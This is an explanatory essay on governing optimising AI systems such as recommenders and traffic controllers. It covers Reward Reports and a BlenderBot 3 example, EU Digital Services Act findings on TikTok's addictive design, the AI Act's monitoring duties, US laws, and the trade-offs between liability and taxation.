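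Gilbert and colleagues want scrutiny before deployment because the risks come from the specification, and checking individual outputs will not reveal them. A reviewer can test whether a face-recognition model identifies a photograph correctly, but each decision of a traffic controller may look sensible even if the controller gradually moves traffic into side streets. Gilbert and colleagues would also like the designers of such systems to become more like civil engineers, whose qualifications public authorities certify.

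The argument for review before release is strongest where damage is hard to undo, for example when creators have left a platform for good. A review can't list effects that nobody expects, but it can make a company write down what it has left out and what it will monitor.

### What a Reward Report contains

A Reward Report is a document of this kind that the deployer writes before release and revises while the system is in use. It describes what the system optimises and why, which adds to existing formats such as model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. The table lists the report's six sections, with invented entries for the video app from the previous section.

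| Section | Some of its questions | Possible entry for the video app |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and since when? | The ranking team, since January |
| Optimisation intent | What does the reward count? Which oversight metrics are not in it? | Watch time. The share of sensational uploads |
| Institutional interface | Who else has a stake, and how can they contest decisions? | Creators, through an appeals desk |
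| Implementation | Which dynamics does the optimisation include, and which does it leave outside as drift? | Includes viewers' boredom, leaves out creators' reactions |
| Evaluation | How did the designers test it, and how far can we trust the tests? | A two-week A/B test, too short to detect creators' reactions |
| System maintenance | When will someone revise the report, and what has changed so far? | Every six months, or if a monthly sample exceeds a threshold |

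The question about drift explicitly covers exogenous feedback that the designer knows about. An oversight metric is a number that matters for supervision but is not part of the reward, and the designer has to explain why it was left out and why someone should monitor it. An update trigger is an event that forces an early revision, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold. Gilbert and colleagues also suggest giving a defined group of affected people the power to demand an audit.

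The changelog records each revision and the reason for it. In the invented report for the Project Flow traffic controller, the reward after deployment is disappointing, so the system is reviewed and the controlled stretch of road is lengthened from 500 to 800 metres.

A useful trigger has to allow for measurement error. The video app had to stop favouring sensational videos when they reached 24% of uploads to keep them below 30% later. But if the true share is 24%, a random sample of 400 uploads will show less than 24% about half the time. A trigger set at 20% would go off about 97% of the time at that true share, but it would also cause some false alarms.

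### The BlenderBot 3 report

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. It searched the web, remembered earlier conversations and collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for later training. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for the chatbot from public documents, with help from Meta's team.

The entry that should cover drift says only that the chatbot runs online on personal computers and that the writer knows of no way to build it into other products. It doesn't mention how the chatbot might change its users or the websites it searches. The entry on measurement is blank. The oversight metrics include the share of messages on unsafe topics and users' ratings, neither of which would show whether people were coming to depend on the chatbot.

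Meta had not published how often it would retrain BlenderBot 3, and its team had not specified any event that would trigger a revision. The report suggests that a major public controversy might trigger one, like the controversy over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting offensive messages. As of January 2023, the changelog recorded no updates to the model.

The exercise revealed a weakness in the feedback that Meta planned to learn from. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of the larger model's messages and flagged about 1% as off topic. If people rate only exceptionally good or bad replies, the ratings provide little information about ordinary ones, and the chatbot may be worse than they suggest. The report identified this weakness by asking whether Meta's measurements were valid, using figures the company had already published.

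Gilbert and colleagues also wrote the paper's other examples, which cover a game-playing system, a film recommender and the traffic controller, and they invite others to add reports to a public collection. The examples show that the questions make sense for quite different systems, but not how candidly a company would answer them about its own product.

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues say that the reports would make harm more foreseeable, which would help claimants to prove negligence. For that reason, a company's lawyers might advise against candour. A company that writes "creators may turn to sensational videos" creates evidence against itself, while one that leaves the entry blank can say it did not foresee the harm. Voluntary reports are therefore likely to be vaguest about the greatest risks. The law could counter this by making the reports compulsory and treating a missing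 entry as a failure in its own right.

### Which branch of law applies

The white paper also pairs each kind of feedback with a branch of law: control feedback with antitrust law, behavioural feedback with liability, and exogenous feedback with administrative law, which governs how public agencies act.

The last pairing rests on an analogy between agencies, which protect a domain in ways that no statute can fully spell out, and exogenous feedback, which occurs beyond what a specification covers. The analogy works best when a private system does a public job, such as recommending which businesses to close during an epidemic. The white paper cites a proposal by legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that courts should hold such systems to the constitutional limits that bind the government. One of their tests is whether the function has traditionally belonged only to government.

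A video feed would fail that test, as would most of the systems in which researchers have looked for exogenous feedback. To cover effects on viewers, creators and newspapers, a law would have to apply directly to private platforms.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024 (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*). It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the design of their services, including their recommenders. These risks include harm to minors, to people's mental health and to public debate. The platforms must repeat the assessment every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

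These duties apply whether or not the harm lowers the platform's revenue, so on paper the Act requires a deployer to look beyond its own objective. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president in charge of this area, said the Act makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

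On 6 February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the Act because features such as infinite scroll and autoplay encourage compulsive use. TikTok already gave users aged 13 to 17 a one-hour daily limit, but the Commission considered the warning too easy to dismiss, according to Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok's addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026). It also found that TikTok's parental controls took too much time and technical effort to set up. In July the Commission turned to Instagram and Facebook, as Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reported.

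A second preliminary finding on TikTok's design, on 6 November 2026, concerned the recommender itself. If someone repeatedly watches videos about sadness or body image, the feed shows more of them, and the Commission believes that this can worsen anxiety and eating disorders. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users pressing "not interested". The Commission suggested, among other changes, that TikTok rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly.

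Here a regulator is proposing to change the specification. But removing viewing time from the algorithm's inputs would not necessarily remove the incentive to increase it, because TikTok's engineers could still keep whichever version produced the most of it. The Commission would also have to look at how the company decides which versions to launch.

Screen-time breaks are another remedy that needs testing before anyone relies on it. In February the Commission asked for effective breaks, including at night, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. Late-night use increased on the Chinese platform whose celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. A break that stops the feed may work much better than a friendly clip, but only an experiment on the platform would show whether it does.

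A platform also can't be sure in advance what the law forbids. Isola notes that "addictive design" has no precise definition, and argues that it describes a whole service rather than a single feature. On this view, infinite scroll keeps people watching partly because they never know when the next good video will come, as with a slot machine. A company that removed infinite scroll but kept its recommender and notifications might still break the law. A flexible standard helps regulators deal with new designs, but it gives engineers no threshold to build into a constraint.

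The findings on design concern the people who use these apps. The Act's list of risks is wider, and could presumably cover the effect of Facebook's ranking on the European parties that said they had changed their positions to suit it. To show that effect, the Commission would need evidence about parties and voters as well as users.

### Researchers' access and the speed of enforcement

The Act also gives researchers a right to certain data from large platforms. On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta fail to provide adequate access, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*.

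Access would let outsiders check what a feed recommends and whether a new ranking coincides with a change in what creators make. It would not let them control the ranking, so they could not vary it between towns or countries to measure effects on a whole society. A regulator that wants such evidence would have to persuade or require the platform to run the experiment.

Enforcement has been slow. The case against X began in 2023 and led to the first fine under the Act in December 2025, which Computer Weekly puts at £104 million. The grounds included X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The investigation of TikTok began in 2024, and the findings of November 2026 were still preliminary. TikTok can respond to them, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. A company can retrain its recommender many times in those years, so by the time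 the Commission decides, the algorithm may differ greatly from the one it examined.

### The AI Act's monitoring duties

The EU's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems are still being phased in, comes closer to the idea of a living document. It will require providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, this post-market monitoring must cover interaction with other AI systems. If the systems keep learning, providers will also have to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

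Gilbert and colleagues complained in 2023 that governance frameworks, including the draft of this Act, often assume a static system. The duties in the final Act partly address that complaint, but they mainly concern whether a system continues to meet the Act's own requirements. A system could meet those requirements while shifting burdens onto people they don't mention.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, so a learned controller that protects a grid could fall under the Act. The list does not name ordinary social media recommenders. A household thermostat that preheats at six is probably not a safety component of the grid, even if a million of them together cause a peak in demand.

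### Lawsuits and state laws in the United States

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so American plaintiffs tend to challenge an app's design instead of particular videos. According to Computer Weekly, several US states have sued TikTok over addictive features that they say damage children's mental health.

Proving that a company broke a rule is easier than proving that its product made someone ill. TikTok and ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million to settle a lawsuit over federal protections for children's privacy, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*. In such a case, the government has to show that the company broke a rule about children's data, but doesn't have to show how its feed affected their health.

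New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. Proving a violation of these laws also doesn't require showing that the feed harmed a child. The laws require companies to change their products but not to investigate what other effects those products have. They also do not restrict adults' feeds. If adults account for most viewing, creators still have nearly as much reason to make sensational videos, and minors will still find them in the catalogue.

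### Taxing the harm or paying damages

Economists usually prefer to put a price on the harm and let the company decide how to reduce it. This works well in Pigou's example of two roads, where a toll on the narrow road worth 30 minutes of a driver's time makes both roads equally attractive when half the drivers use each. The toll equals the delay that a driver on the narrow road causes the others at that split. The drivers are no better off than before, but the government now has the toll money and can return it to them.

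The government can set the right toll because it can measure travel times, but no comparable measurement exists for the harm a video feed does. An hour of extreme diet videos may do much more harm than an hour of chess lessons, but a tax on viewing time would be the same for both, so the platform would have no reason to replace the diet videos with chess lessons. A tax on diet videos would need a definition of them, and creators could make videos that fall just outside it, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

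Under liability, no one has to set a price in advance, because a court assesses the damage afterwards. But someone has to show what caused the damage. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 teenagers would develop an eating disorder anyway, and that a feed raises the number to 13. Among a million teenage users, that is 3,000 extra cases.

| Cases per 1,000 without the feed | With the feed | Chance that the feed caused a given case | Cases the company pays for, per million users | Cases it caused |
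|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 23% | 0 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 21 | 52% | 21,000 | 11,000 |

A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If these statistics were the only evidence, every claimant in the first row would lose and every claimant in the second would win, including the 10,000 who would have become ill anyway. A court could instead make the company pay 23% of each claimant's loss in the first row, so that the total matches the harm it caused. Real claimants also have individual evidence, such as their viewing history and medical records, so in practice some claimants in the same row could win while others lose.

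Even the proportional rule requires knowing that the rate rose from 10 to 13, and an ordinary experiment misses harm that also reaches the control group, for example through classmates. Most teenagers use several apps, so each company can blame the others.

Responsibility can be just as hard to divide within one system. The white paper imagines a fleet of self-driving cars that learns to exploit the traffic signals in a residential area. The fault may lie with designers who failed to document the behaviour, with city planners who approved the fleet despite a documented risk, or with managers who hid the documents. Honestly completed Reward Reports would help a court decide who was responsible.

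### The platforms' reply

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November it told Reuters that the new findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gave users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Neither denial is evidence, but there is a serious objection about causation. Unhappy teenagers may seek out sad videos, in which case unhappiness and watching sad videos would go together even if the feed did no harm.

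TikTok is in a better position than anyone to test the Commission's main claim about individual users. It could turn off the viewing-time signal for a random group of users, see how many sad videos they were shown, and ask them some weeks later how they felt. The result would not cover effects that reach everybody.

Platforms also argue that ranking is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own content standards. The Court left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to user behaviour. A recommender optimised only for watch time might therefore have less protection than one with editorial rules. The speech argument is weaker against a duty to measure effects than against an order to change a ranking, although a company might object that compulsory reporting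 forces it to speak.

The objection has some merit. TikTok says that no single approach to screen time suits everyone, according to Nairametrics, and a feed that didn't use viewing time would have less data to learn from. If people rate videos as rarely as they rated BlenderBot 3's messages, a feed that relied on ratings would take much longer to identify a user's interest in chess. Recommendations would probably be worst for new users and people who never rate videos.

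A platform could reduce this drawback by keeping viewing time as a signal but letting an explicit request override it. Someone who pressed "not interested" on a diet video would stop seeing diet videos, however long she had watched the last one. This would do less to help people who are harmed by what they watch but never ask for it to stop.
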